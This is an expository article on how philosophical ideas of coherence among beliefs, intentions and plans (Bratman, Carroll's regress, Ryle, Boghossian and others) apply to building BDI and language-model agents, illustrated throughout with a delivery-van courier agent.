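# Enforcing coherence between beliefs, goals and plans in AI agents

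## What it means for an agent's beliefs, goals and plans to cohere

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers usually describe agents in terms borrowed from human psychology, as having beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching those goals. Coherence is the fit among these beliefs, goals and plans. Philosophers have studied the same property in people since the 1970s and now mostly call it structural rationality. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, distinguishes this fit among a person's attitudes from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to one's reasons, for instance by believing what the evidence supports.

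Suppose a courier agent, a program that drives a delivery van, has the goal of delivering a parcel by 17:00, believes that the bridge is closed, and plans to cross the bridge. Its belief and its plan don't cohere, even if the bridge is in fact open or the parcel isn't worth delivering. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) that one can recognise incoherence without knowing anything about the agent's situation or its evidence.

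### The requirements

Most of the requirements that concern plans go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) and his planning theory of intention. An intention, in this theory, is a plan to which the agent has committed itself, as distinct from something it merely wants. The courier may want to finish early and also want to take on extra jobs, and there is nothing incoherent in wanting both. Once it commits itself to a delivery, stricter standards apply. With the consistency of beliefs added to Bratman's demands, there are five requirements that the courier can break:

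- Its beliefs must be consistent with one another, and they are not if it believes that the bridge is closed all afternoon and also that the bridge is open at 16:30.
- It must intend what it believes necessary for the ends it intends (means-end coherence), and it fails to if it intends to deliver by 17:00, believes that it will do so only if it now sets its course for the tunnel, and forms no intention to go there.
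- Its intentions must be compatible with its beliefs, and they are not if it intends to cross a bridge that it believes it cannot cross.
- Its intentions must be compatible with one another, and they are not if it intends to be at the customer's door at 17:00 and at a depot across town at the same minute.
- Its intentions must be stable over time, and they are not if it settles on the tunnel, then stops at every junction to weigh the ferry again, having learned nothing new.

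Means-end coherence is a narrow requirement. According to Niko Kolodny and John Brunero's *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), an agent breaches it if the agent intends at time *t* to do E, believes at *t* that it will do E only if it intends at *t* to do M, and does not intend at *t* to do M. A breach requires the agent to believe that M is necessary, not just sufficient, so a courier that knows the ferry would also get its parcel there on time can refuse the tunnel without incoherence. The agent must also believe that intending M is necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth and knows that this will hurt need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. Finally, the agent must believe that the intention is necessary now. The courier will have to ask for a signature at the door, but it need not intend this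 at noon if it can rely on forming the intention when it arrives.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for an agent to commit to plans in advance. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so an agent that left every decision to the last moment would often decide badly or too late. Agents also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans serve both needs because they are partial and the agent fills them in by stages. The courier's intention to deliver by 17:00 raises the problem of how to cross the river. Its beliefs and other commitments then filter the solutions, ruling out the closed bridge and any route that would make it miss an earlier delivery. It can compare the remaining options, such as the tunnel and the ferry, by cost and speed. If the courier's plans contradicted its beliefs, the filter would let through routes that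 cannot work, and if it never filled the plans in, it would have no way to carry them out.

An agent with stable plans must still reconsider them sometimes. If the courier intends to take the tunnel, it has to reconsider when it comes to believe that it can't, but not when it learns of another advantage of the tunnel. Cases between these are harder, such as when the toll turns out to be higher than expected. Bratman holds that an agent may reasonably stick to its plan in such a case, even if it would reasonably have changed its mind had it reconsidered, because reconsidering takes time and effort and can disrupt other plans built around the first.

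All five requirements have critics. An author who stands by every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some claim in it is surely false has inconsistent beliefs, which many philosophers think reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records that some critics allow an agent to intend two things that it knows it cannot both achieve, in the hope of achieving one. Others call the requirements on intention a "myth" and hold that there are only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another. The first four requirements also apply to an agent's state at a single moment, yet any agent with finite resources needs time to absorb new information, and nobody has a principled account of how much time it may take. For the courier, it is enough in practice that the plan changes before the van reaches the bridge.

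### Coherence, truth and good goals

Coherence requirements forbid certain combinations of attitudes, and an agent can usually leave a forbidden combination in more than one way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, Kolodny and Brunero list three ways to resolve means-end incoherence. A courier might intend to deliver on time, believe that it must take the tunnel to do so, and not intend to take it. It can form the missing intention, give up the intention to deliver on time, or give up the belief that the tunnel is necessary. Giving up the belief seems the least rational of these. On the reading philosophers call "wide-scope", however, all three satisfy the requirement, because it demands only that the agent leave the forbidden combination.

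A courier agent that plans to cross a bridge it believes is closed can make itself coherent by wrongly deciding that the bridge is open. Its belief and plan then agree, but the van still arrives at a barrier. One can still criticise how the courier reached its new belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat wishful thinking as a fault in the process that forms a belief, which need not show in the resulting set of beliefs and wishes. Anyone who inspected the courier only after it had changed its mind would find no conflict between its belief and its plan.

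Kolodny and Brunero give two examples of people who are coherent but flawed in other ways. In one, a woman intends to drink a gin and tonic, mistakes petrol for gin, and intends to mix the petrol with tonic. In the other, a madman intends to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start it, and intends to press the button. Both have intentions that cohere with their beliefs. More coherence would not correct the woman's false belief or the madman's goal, and everyone else would be better off if the madman's plans did not cohere. Making an agent coherent therefore does not by itself make it accurate or safe, though an agent that ignores its accurate beliefs gets no benefit from them.

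### Premises, rules and mechanisms

Suppose the courier's memory holds two statements, "The bridge is closed" and "If the bridge is closed, the van must take the tunnel". These are premises, which are statements that an agent holds or receives and can reason from. A rule of inference permits a step from statements of certain forms to a statement of another form. The rule that applies here is *modus ponens*, which permits the step from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q", for any statements P and Q. A mechanism is the process in the running agent that changes its beliefs, plans or actions. In the courier, it might be code that finds the two statements, writes "The van must take the tunnel" into memory and replaces the route.

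A written rule of inference is only a statement until something applies it, which is the point of a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. It is easy to mistake such a rule for another premise because both can be written down. A courier can accept both statements about the bridge, accept *modus ponens* as a third, and still drive to the bridge. Bratman describes something similar in human planning. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, and could not do so regularly without getting hopelessly confused. Habits determine whether they reconsider, by affecting what they notice and what they see as a problem.

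The word "compel" is ambiguous in the same way. To say that the premises compel the courier to conclude that it must take the tunnel may mean that they cause it to draw the conclusion, or that they make it irrational not to. Either can be true without the other. A courier that has both premises in memory but no code that uses them can be called incoherent, but nothing causes it to draw the conclusion. A faulty wire might switch the van to the tunnel whenever it rains, which would cause the right plan on a wet day without giving the courier any reason for it.

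Some philosophers go further and argue that a requirement of rationality must be possible to violate. If they are right, an agent built so that it could not be incoherent would not be obeying a requirement at all. This is not a problem for engineers, who need a mechanism that reliably causes the agent to be in states the requirements permit. They can still use the requirements to judge how well the mechanism works.

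### Two kinds of agent

A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program modelled on Bratman's theory. It has separate stores for its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted, and a library of ready-made plans, usually written by a programmer. A fixed loop takes in new events, updates the stores, selects plans, carries out the next step and discards plans that have succeeded or become impossible. When a courier of this kind receives the message about the bridge, the loop adds "bridge closed" to the belief store, and on a later pass it can drop the plan to cross and select another from the library. The stores and the loop belong to the agent's architecture, the fixed part that determines how it uses its beliefs, goals and plans. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, singles out two ideas that explain why the model has lasted: the agent does not replan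 at every disturbance, but it does revise its intentions when the conditions for them fail.

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop that reads text, reasons in text and issues actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the model's reasoning, the request and the result to the prompt, and gives the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. Instructions, facts, earlier reasoning and plans therefore all reach the model as text in one context,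 the stretch of text it can take in at once. How the model processes that text depends on its weights, the numbers fixed by training.

Codex has no belief store for a loop to update. When the working directory changes during a session, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place, partly because the model needs less computation to process a prompt if its beginning stays the same. A courier built this way might have "The bridge is open" near the top of its context and "The bridge is closed" further down, and the model would have to treat the later statement as current. It is also less obvious what counts as a belief of such an agent. It could be a sentence in the context, something encoded in the weights, or whatever best explains what the agent does.

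Codex also shows the difference between a written rule and a mechanism. One message in the prompt describes the sandbox, which limits the files the agent's commands can access. The model uses the message as a premise in its reasoning, but the sandbox restricts the commands however the model interprets it.

### Four ways to repair the courier

To stop the courier from planning to cross closed bridges, a programmer could add code that searches its adopted plans whenever a belief changes and deletes any plan with a step the agent now believes impossible. This is the natural fix for a BDI agent, because its plans and beliefs are stored in known places and in a form that code can compare.

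Another repair leaves the planner unchanged and puts a checker between plan and action. The checker compares each proposed route with the list of closed roads and sends back any route that uses one. Nowaczyk describes such a design for a fleet of electric service vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, a language model may propose a diagnosis and steps to take, a verifier tests the proposal against known failure modes and company policy, and another component checks the details of each command before anything runs. If a check fails, the system takes no action on the vehicle and calls a human.

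The easiest fix is to add "Never plan a route over a road that you believe to be closed" to the courier's instructions. For a language model agent, this takes a minute and requires no programming. The sentence gives the model another premise but doesn't change the weights or the loop, so its effect depends on how the model already responds to such sentences.

Finally, developers can train the courier. They might run it through many simulated deliveries, score each route by whether it avoids the reported closures, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring routes become more likely. This changes the process that turns the prompt into a route, even if the prompt stays the same. The developers then have to test whether a courier trained on closed bridges also avoids a closed tunnel or a cancelled ferry.

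## Carroll's regress: why another premise does not produce the conclusion

A programmer who adds "Never plan a route over a road that you believe to be closed" to the courier's instructions gives the courier another premise. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in the journal *Mind* about a reasoner that accepts premise after premise and never draws the conclusion. Moktefi and Abeles (2016), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a collection of essays on the dialogue, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers have since discussed it for more than a century without agreeing on a solution, and many scholars doubt that Carroll had a specific purpose in writing it.

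### The dialogue

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise takes a short argument from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry and has Achilles write it in his notebook:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Both of them agree that readers of Euclid will grant that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes a reader who accepts A and B but does not accept the hypothetical statement that connects them to Z:

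- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

It asks Achilles to treat it as such a reader and to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, on condition that he writes C down with the others. Achilles now claims that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this claim is another hypothetical, which a reader might also fail to accept:

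- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D as readily as it accepted C, then asks what would happen if it still refused to accept Z. Achilles replies that Logic would "take you by the throat, and force you to do it". The Tortoise answers that whatever Logic tells it is worth writing down, and has Achilles add E, which states that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

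The Tortoise accepts every statement Achilles asks it to, but never infers Z from them. Each time Achilles describes that inference, the Tortoise accepts his description as another premise without making the inference. Carroll's regress is the endless series of added premises that results.

### A small formal version

A formal system in logic consists of axioms, which are the formulas it starts from, and rules of inference. In a proof, every line is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Let X stand for "The bridge is closed" and Y for "The van must take the tunnel". Write X → Y for "if X, then Y", and X ∧ Y for "X and Y". Now take a system with two axioms and no rules:

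1. X
2. X → Y

Without rules, a proof can contain only the axioms. Y is not an axiom, so the system never yields it. The axioms still entail Y, meaning that they cannot both be true while Y is false. Of the four ways to assign "true" and "false" to X and Y, only one makes both axioms true, and it also makes Y true. Entailment is a relation among statements that holds whether or not anyone or anything derives the conclusion.

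Achilles would add the hypothetical that connects the two axioms to Y, and then the next one:

3. (X ∧ (X → Y)) → Y
4. (X ∧ (X → Y) ∧ ((X ∧ (X → Y)) → Y)) → Y

Both additions are true whatever X and Y are, and neither is Y. Every later addition will also be a conditional that ends in "→ Y", so even a system with the whole infinite series as axioms would not yield Y. The number of letters also doubles with each line, from one in the first line above to eight in the fourth.

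If one instead adds modus ponens as a rule of inference, applying it once to lines 1 and 2 yields Y, and lines 3 and 4 are unnecessary. In the courier, running code applies the rule. Copying the code's text into memory would not have the same effect, because the copy would be one more entry for some other process to use. Yudkowsky's *Created Already In Motion* calls the running process a "dynamic".

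Carroll's own example differs from this one because A and B do not have the form P and P → Q, so a system whose only rule is modus ponens cannot derive Z from them. If someone adds C in the form A → (B → Z), however, one application of modus ponens yields B → Z and another yields Z. The added premise helps here because the system already has a rule that can use it. Logicians who want a system with few rules rely on this. They can replace the rule that permits inferring P from P ∧ Q with the axiom (P ∧ Q) → P and get the same results with modus ponens. If they replaced modus ponens itself with an axiom and kept no other rule, the system would have no way to use the axiom and could prove nothing beyond its axioms, although some systems with rules and no axioms can prove many theorems.

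The distinction between premises and rules of inference was less clear in 1895 than it is now. Simchen (*Rules and Self-Citation*, 2023) argues that Carroll and his contemporaries, including the young Bertrand Russell, treated logic as having a single level, on which the permission to draw a conclusion could appear alongside the premises. The mature idea of a formal system developed decades later, with Rudolf Carnap, Kurt Gödel and others.

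### Three mistakes

The philosopher G. F. Schueler compares the dialogue with the case of a man who agrees that he ought to help a woman across the street and then doesn't. Schueler finds three mistakes in Achilles' reasoning. Achilles thinks that C strengthens the argument for Z. He thinks that if the Tortoise reasonably accepts A and B, and these entail Z, it must be reasonable for the Tortoise to accept Z. He also thinks that if accepting Z is the reasonable thing to do, the Tortoise will do it. His remark that Logic would take the Tortoise by the throat combines all three mistakes.

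C adds nothing to the argument because it only claims that A and B are enough for Z. If they are enough, the argument did not need C, and if they are not, C is false. The philosopher James Thomson traces the trouble to Achilles' request that the Tortoise accept C. The Tortoise has just said that it is not "as yet" under any logical necessity to accept Z, which is wrong because A and B entail Z whatever the Tortoise thinks of C. Achilles should have asked what it found doubtful in C. By asking it to accept C instead, he implied that the original argument had a gap, and a Tortoise that seriously doubted C would have refused.

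Thomson also denies that the dialogue repeats one difficulty forever, because a reader who doubts C has not understood equality, while one who doubts D has not understood the word "if". Someone could easily have the first problem without the second. For instance, a person who trusts only arguments that a truth table can verify would reject the step from A and B to Z but accept the step from A, B and C to Z. If he asked for proof of the latter, Achilles could show him the table. So on Thomson's reading, the Tortoise cheats by changing its complaint each time Achilles gives it what it asked for, and the infinite series is a distraction.

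Thomson is right about validity, and right that a reader who rejects one argument need not reject the next. But his answer assumes a reader who will draw a conclusion from a truth table. A reader who never drew conclusions could accept that the table is correct and stop there. Thomson replies that refusing at this stage shows something about the Tortoise, not the argument, but someone who has to build the Tortoise is concerned with exactly how it behaves.

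### Giving up a premise

Achilles is also wrong, for a different reason, to believe that entailment settles what the Tortoise should accept. Schueler supposes that the Tortoise had earlier measured the two sides and found one longer than the other. On learning that A and B entail Z, it might then reasonably start to doubt A or B. Schueler credits the point to Gilbert Harman, who distinguished what follows from a set of statements from how a person should change her beliefs. A, B and the denial of Z cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which of them to give up.

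Suppose the courier's memory contains X, X → Y and "not Y", the last because the dispatcher has said that vans needn't use the tunnel today. These three statements are inconsistent, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent pair, so consistency alone does not favour accepting Y. If the van's camera shows traffic flowing over the bridge, the courier should probably drop X. A program whose only operation is modus ponens would instead add Y and keep "not Y", so its beliefs would still be incoherent even though it had applied the rule correctly. Because modus ponens only adds statements, a programmer who wants coherence also needs a process that can remove them and some way of choosing which to remove.

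According to Moktefi and Abeles, the logician John Woods reads the dialogue as an early version of Harman's idea. That may give Carroll too much credit, since his Tortoise never proposes giving up A or B.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Schueler's remaining mistake is to assume that a reasoner will believe whatever it has most reason to believe. People fail to do so because they aren't paying attention, or because the conclusion would damage a pet theory or a friend's reputation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that such failures show what it is to know a rule.

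Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this and recites it with the premises, but still cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can keep adding such statements without end. According to Ryle, the teacher has mistaken a lack of ability for a lack of information. Knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some facts to accepting others, which people show by reasoning well and catching fallacies. People could do this before Aristotle wrote any rules down, and a pupil can memorise all of Aristotle's rules and still argue badly.

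Ryle's chess player is perhaps a clearer example, because nobody expects a list of maxims to make a good player. A strong player might tell a weak one every rule and tactical tip he can think of, and the weak player might memorise them all and still play badly. One could object that he doesn't really know the tips, since he isn't thinking of them at the right moment. Ryle replies that a stupid player would be unlikely to think of the right tip when he needed it, and if by luck he did, he might not see that it applied, or how to apply it. A further tip about how to apply tips would have the same problem.

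In a 1979 paper, Barry Stroud drew a more general conclusion that does not depend on identifying knowledge of rules with skill. When someone believes one thing on the basis of others, something besides a further proposition she accepts must be responsible for the connection. His conclusion does not specify what that is. It could be an ability, a habit or, in a machine, a piece of code.

Corine Besson (2010), in *Propositions, Dispositions and Logical Knowledge*, defends the view that knowing modus ponens means knowing a truth, namely that Q follows from P and "if P, then Q". She opposes the popular view, which she traces to Ryle, that such knowledge is fundamentally a disposition to infer. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it.

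She does not think Carroll's own version of the regress has much force against her, since one can easily reply that a rule should not be added as a premise to an argument that follows that rule. She therefore restates the problem without the added premise. Suppose someone knows that P and that if P, then Q, and also knows as a fact that modus ponens is valid. Explaining how knowing these three facts gets the person to Q is no easier than explaining how knowing the first two does.

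Besson argues against the popular view with examples of people who know the rule but lack the tendency to use it. Someone might be sure that each inference by modus ponens takes her a step closer to hell. She knows the rule but takes care never to use it, and gets by with other forms of argument. Some philosophers, such as Vann McGee, think that modus ponens has counterexamples. They understand "if" as well as anyone does, though on some accounts a disposition to infer by modus ponens is part of understanding it.

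A defender of dispositions can answer that these people do have the tendency but something blocks it, as an antidote can block the effects of a poisonous mushroom that is still poisonous. The tendency would then have to lie below conscious thought. Besson considers two models for it and rejects both. Modus ponens does not seem to be like the inborn rules of grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed, because people rarely make mistakes with those rules but often make mistakes with modus ponens. It might belong to an inborn language of thought, but Jerry Fodor, the best-known advocate of such a language, held that thinking in it requires mental representations, so knowing modus ponens would be knowing a proposition after all.

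Her positive proposal is less developed, and she describes her paper as mainly negative. She suggests that people can know that the rule is true without thinking of it each time they use it, so this knowledge need not appear as an extra premise. In *Knowing how to reason logically*, she argues that Ryle's appeal to skill does little to avoid the regress either.

Besson's frightened reasoner is good evidence that knowing a rule is different from tending to follow it. But the example also shows that someone can know that modus ponens is valid without using it to infer anything. Even if Besson is right about what logical knowledge is, a courier with "Modus ponens is valid" in its memory would still need a process that draws conclusions.

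Harman's point complicates the dispositional view. In *Logical knowledge and ordinary reasoning*, Besson (2012) objects that a disposition to infer by a principle conflicts with the ordinary practice of revising one's premises instead. A definition by Paul Boghossian, which Besson discusses in her earlier paper, allows for such revision. Under this definition, a person who believes P and "if P, then Q" is disposed either to believe Q or to reject one of those two premises. This is a better specification for a courier than modus ponens alone, but it does not settle when the courier should accept Q and when it should reject a premise.

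### Reasoning without first checking the rule

Boghossian's own interest in Carroll concerns justification. Someone who infers Q from P and "if P, then Q" usually ends up with a justified belief. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian argues that the natural explanation for this, that she can tell the inference is a good one, is circular.

His example is a man who reads in a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. The man sees from the calendar that today is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. Suppose that his conclusion is justified only if he can first know that his inference is valid, and that he knows in general that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this knowledge, he has to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is such an inference, and that it is therefore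 valid. But this reasoning is itself an inference of the kind he was trying to justify. Even if he could simply see that the particular inference is valid, he would still have to reason from its validity to the claim that he is justified in drawing the conclusion.

Boghossian also rejects the opposite extreme, which requires only that the inference be valid, whether or not the thinker can tell that it is. The premise that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2 entails that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This is Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after more than three centuries of attempts by mathematicians. Somebody who drew the conclusion in one step, without knowing the proof, would be right by luck and would not be justified.

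Boghossian concludes that the most basic reasoning is "blind but blameless". The thinker makes the inference without first establishing that it is valid, and she does nothing wrong. To explain why she is blameless, he explores the idea that inferring by modus ponens is part of having the concept "if". This explanation is less secure than the circularity argument, because McGee's case counts against it and Boghossian (2012) acknowledges in *What is inference?* that a correct account of inferring threatens to undermine it.

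The circularity argument also has opponents. Crispin Wright has suggested that someone who takes the idea of checking seriously can say that recognising an inference as valid justifies the conclusion directly, without serving as a premise in further reasoning. *Carroll's Regress, Guidance and Explicit Representation* (Besson 2021) also argues that accounts on which justification must be available to the thinker are not open to regresses of this kind. If either is right, the man with the concert schedule may need to see that his inference is valid, but both agree with Boghossian that he does not need to use its validity as a premise.

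### A licence that cites itself

The Tortoise can always ask for another hypothetical because each one covers only the premises written before it. C is about A and B, and D is about A, B and C, but D is not about D. Simchen considers what would happen if Achilles had offered a licence that covered itself as well:

- (L) From A, B and L, Z follows.

Suppose the Tortoise accepts A, B and L, then makes its usual complaint that it has not yet accepted that Z follows from all of these. L is the claim that Z follows from A, B and L, so the Tortoise has already accepted it. Its position is therefore contradictory, and Achilles has no further premise to write down.

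Statements about themselves can cause trouble, and Simchen has to take care over how he writes this one. Put as an ordinary conditional, a licence of this kind falls to Curry's paradox, which allows one to prove anything at all. Take the following statement:

- (M) If A, B and M are true, the moon is made of green cheese.

If A, B and M are all true, then the condition in M holds, so the moon is made of green cheese. This argument proves, with no remaining assumptions, that if A, B and M are true, the moon is made of green cheese. That statement is M itself, so M is true. Anyone who also accepts A and B must then accept that the moon is made of green cheese.

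Simchen avoids the paradox by using two conditionals that cite each other but not themselves. Achilles would offer L₁, "If A, B and L₂ are true, Z must be true", and L₂, "If A, B and L₁ are true, Z must be true". Whatever follows from some of a set of premises follows from all of them. So if the Tortoise denies that Z follows from the four premises together, it must also deny that Z follows from A, B and L₂. That means denying L₁, which it has accepted, so it contradicts itself again. A matching pair of conditionals concluding that the moon is made of green cheese would not prove that it is. If A and B are true and the moon is made of rock, one of the pair is true and the other false, which is consistent.

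The Tortoise can still claim to accept L as a truth without accepting it as a guide to what to do, much as Ryle's pupil accepts rules in theory. Simchen finds this unintelligible. He argues that acknowledging that a licence is in force means regarding the behaviour it covers as permitted, and that nobody has explained how a reasoner could do one without the other. He thinks the mistake is to look for rules inside behaviour at all. A rule represents a pattern of behaviour, as a drawing of a machine can represent how the machine moves, and people use such representations to explain, predict and teach. On this view, the Tortoise's failure to conclude Z may be of psychological interest, but it does not threaten rules.

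Simchen's contradiction arises only if the Tortoise has attitudes towards licences, and it rules out only one description of those attitudes. He accepts that the Tortoise could still fail to infer the conclusion. In the formal system without rules, adding L as an axiom causes no contradiction and yields no further conclusions, because no part of the system acknowledges or refuses licences.

His account of rules fits programs rather well, however. He points out that the rule for addition does not specify whether someone adding 57 and 68 should start with the tens or the units, and that rules of inference do not specify which premise to consider first. A program has to do these things in some order, so many programs that use different orders can fit the same written rule, and a programmer who has the rule still has to choose among them.

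### What does not follow from the regress

Rules of inference can be put into words, although some readers take the dialogue to show otherwise. "From P and 'if P, then Q', infer Q" states modus ponens completely. Programmers also store rules as text. A rule interpreter is a program that reads rules from a file and carries them out, so adding a line to the file can change what the program does. But the file cannot replace the interpreter. If the interpreter's own instructions are also written in a file, the computer needs some other means of carrying those out. Eventually, this requires circuits that carry out instructions without reading any about how to do so.

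The dialogue does not show that drawing conclusions is unjustified either. It would show this only if a justified reasoner first had to accept every premise the Tortoise can think of to license the inference. Thomson rejects this requirement because A and B entail Z without C, and Boghossian rejects it because nobody could meet it without already reasoning justifiably. Neither has to win an argument against the Tortoise, since it has given no reason to doubt Z.

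Reminders can still be useful. Schueler allows that Achilles had some reason to mention C once, since the Tortoise might not have noticed that A and B entail Z. After C failed, Achilles had little reason to expect more from D. Likewise, telling the courier "If the bridge is closed, the van must take the tunnel" can be enough if it knows the bridge is closed, has never connected closed bridges with tunnels, and has code that applies modus ponens. If it already has that sentence in memory and is still heading for the bridge, the programmer should look at the code.

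## From wanting an end to taking the means: the regress in practical reasoning

Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but never draws the conclusion. People can get stuck in a similar way when they reason about what to do. Suppose Nadia wants to pass her driving test on Friday and believes she will pass only if she practises parking, but does not intend to practise. She isn't ill or short of time, and there is nothing she would rather do. A friend might try to help by giving her another belief or another desire.

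### Adding a belief, then a desire

The friend starts with a belief. He tells Nadia that she ought to take the means to her ends, and she agrees. She even draws a conclusion from it, which is more than the Tortoise would do. She now has one desire and three beliefs:

1. I want to pass the test.
2. I will pass only if I practise.
3. I ought to take the means to my ends.
4. I ought to practise.

Nadia still does not intend to practise. To form that intention, she has to go from believing she ought to practise to intending to do it, and she cannot do this just by accepting the items on the list. The friend could add that she ought to intend whatever she believes she ought to do. But Nadia would then infer that she ought to intend to practise, which is another belief about what she ought to do.

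Perhaps she lacks motivation, so the friend gets her to want to take the means to her ends. This desire gives her a second end, which she can't achieve without practising, because practising is a necessary means to her first. She again has an end and a belief about what is necessary for it, but no intention to do what is necessary. A desire to take the means to the second end would leave her in the same position with a third. Kolodny and Brunero, who describe this regress in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say the problem is that she doesn't apply instrumental rationality to her ends. Instrumental rationality is the adoption of suitable means to one's ends, and if she doesn't apply it to the ends she has, she won't apply it to a new one.

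A friend's reminder might still be enough for someone who usually takes the means to her ends and is only wavering.

### Mrs. Ganderhoot at the kerb

Schueler, who found three mistakes in Achilles' reasoning, tells a story in which the missing step is an action. He is about to cross a busy street when old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has been standing on the corner in the rain, points out various facts about her situation. He accepts them all and steps off the kerb without her. She argues that he morally ought to help her across. He comes back, agrees, and steps off again. She checks that he has no conflicting duty, such as giving first aid to someone on the other side, and he agrees that morality requires him to help. After assuring her that he would not lose some great financial advantage by helping, he also agrees that he ought to help her, all things considered. He then sees a gap in the traffic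 and runs across alone.

According to Schueler, Mrs. Ganderhoot would be wrong to think that each "ought" gives him a further reason to help. The rain and the traffic are reasons, and the judgement that he ought to help her only records that he has such reasons. If it were a further reason, a complete list of his reasons would have to include it. The longer list would then support a new "ought", which would have to go on the list too, and so on without end.

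Unlike Nadia, who wants to pass her test, the pedestrian never says that he wants to help, so he may not be neglecting the means to any end of his own. He breaks a different requirement, often called enkrasia, which is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. So the same gap exists for a requirement that has nothing to do with means and ends.

Philosophers disagree about whether the pedestrian has finished reasoning when he runs. If practical reasoning ends in a belief about what to do, he has finished and then fails to act on the result. If it ends in an action, a view called the Aristotelian Thesis, he has not finished. Brunero's *The Conclusion of Practical Reasoning* describes a common objection to this thesis, that something can prevent an action without making the reasoning any worse. If the pedestrian had turned to take Mrs. Ganderhoot's arm and slipped on the wet kerb, we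 would not blame his reasoning. Some critics therefore hold that practical reasoning ends in an intention. This answer is the most useful for judging whether someone's beliefs and plans fit together, because the pedestrian's still fit if he slips but not if he runs.

### Is practical reason only instrumental?

Philosophers once commonly held instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists only in taking the means to one's ends. Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, names David Gauthier and James Dreier as examples and adds that the usual attribution of the view to David Hume may be wrong. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if instrumentalism is true, it is not always rational to be moral. Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions about instrumentalism from the practical regress.

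Under the means/ends rule that Dreier discusses, a person who desires something and believes that an act will bring it about ought to perform that act. Followers of Hume usually hold that reasons for acting depend on desires. If the reason to follow this rule also depended on a desire, someone who lacked that desire would have no reason to follow it. But giving her the desire would not help, any more than it helped Nadia. Dreier concludes that the rule has a special status because its authority cannot come from a desire. A desire gives a person reason to act only if the rule already has authority over her. In his view, moral rules lack this status, since a person who cares nothing for morality can still have reasons to do other things.

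Opponents of desire-based views have used the same point against them. If the reason to take means depends on one norm that no desire supplies, there seems to be no principled way to exclude others, including moral ones. Stephen Finlay describes this strategy in *Against All Reason?* and resists it by doubting that anyone has identified such a norm.

In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) compares reasons to act with reasons to believe. On the usual view, two people with the same evidence and background beliefs have the same reasons for believing something, whatever their goals. Railton looks for an equally goal-independent basis for reasons to act. He considers a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational. She wants to know whether being rational would advance her ends, so her question already shows a commitment to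 instrumental rationality. If she calls this commitment an end that she could drop, Railton replies, "No, on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours." If the argument works, it establishes one commitment that does not depend on her particular goals, without ruling out others.

Kolodny and Brunero answer that the sceptic can think of instrumental rationality as a capacity she exercises rather than as an end. This avoids the regress, and she can still ask why she should exercise that capacity, as people can ask about other capacities, such as the capacity to hold a grudge.

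Simon Blackburn draws a more radical conclusion in "Practical Tortoise Raising", published in *Mind* in 1995. His Tortoise asks whether facts and reason can ever move its will, and Blackburn answers that this always requires something else, which neither facts nor reason control. He returns to Hume's position that passions move people to act. For Blackburn, means-end reasoning has no more power to move anyone than moral reasoning does, so the regress gives no special standing to either.

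Blackburn is right that a description of a motive does not itself motivate anyone. But Nadia already wants to pass, and her desire does not move her to practise. A Humean could say that if she really wanted to pass, she would be moved to practise. This makes taking the means part of wanting the end, so it is hard to see how anyone could want an end and fail to take the means.

Brunero (2005) argues that Dreier and Railton both misjudge what the regress establishes. He holds that instrumental rationality involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. That commitment cannot be one of the things combined, just as the instruction to mix the eggs with the sugar is not an ingredient. This explains why giving Nadia another desire fails, but it does not support instrumentalism, because the same explanation seems to work for any requirement to combine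 attitudes. The pedestrian needed to combine a belief about what he ought to do with an intention, and Mrs. Ganderhoot's additions failed in the same way. Similarly, nobody concludes from Carroll's dialogue that modus ponens is the only requirement of rational belief.

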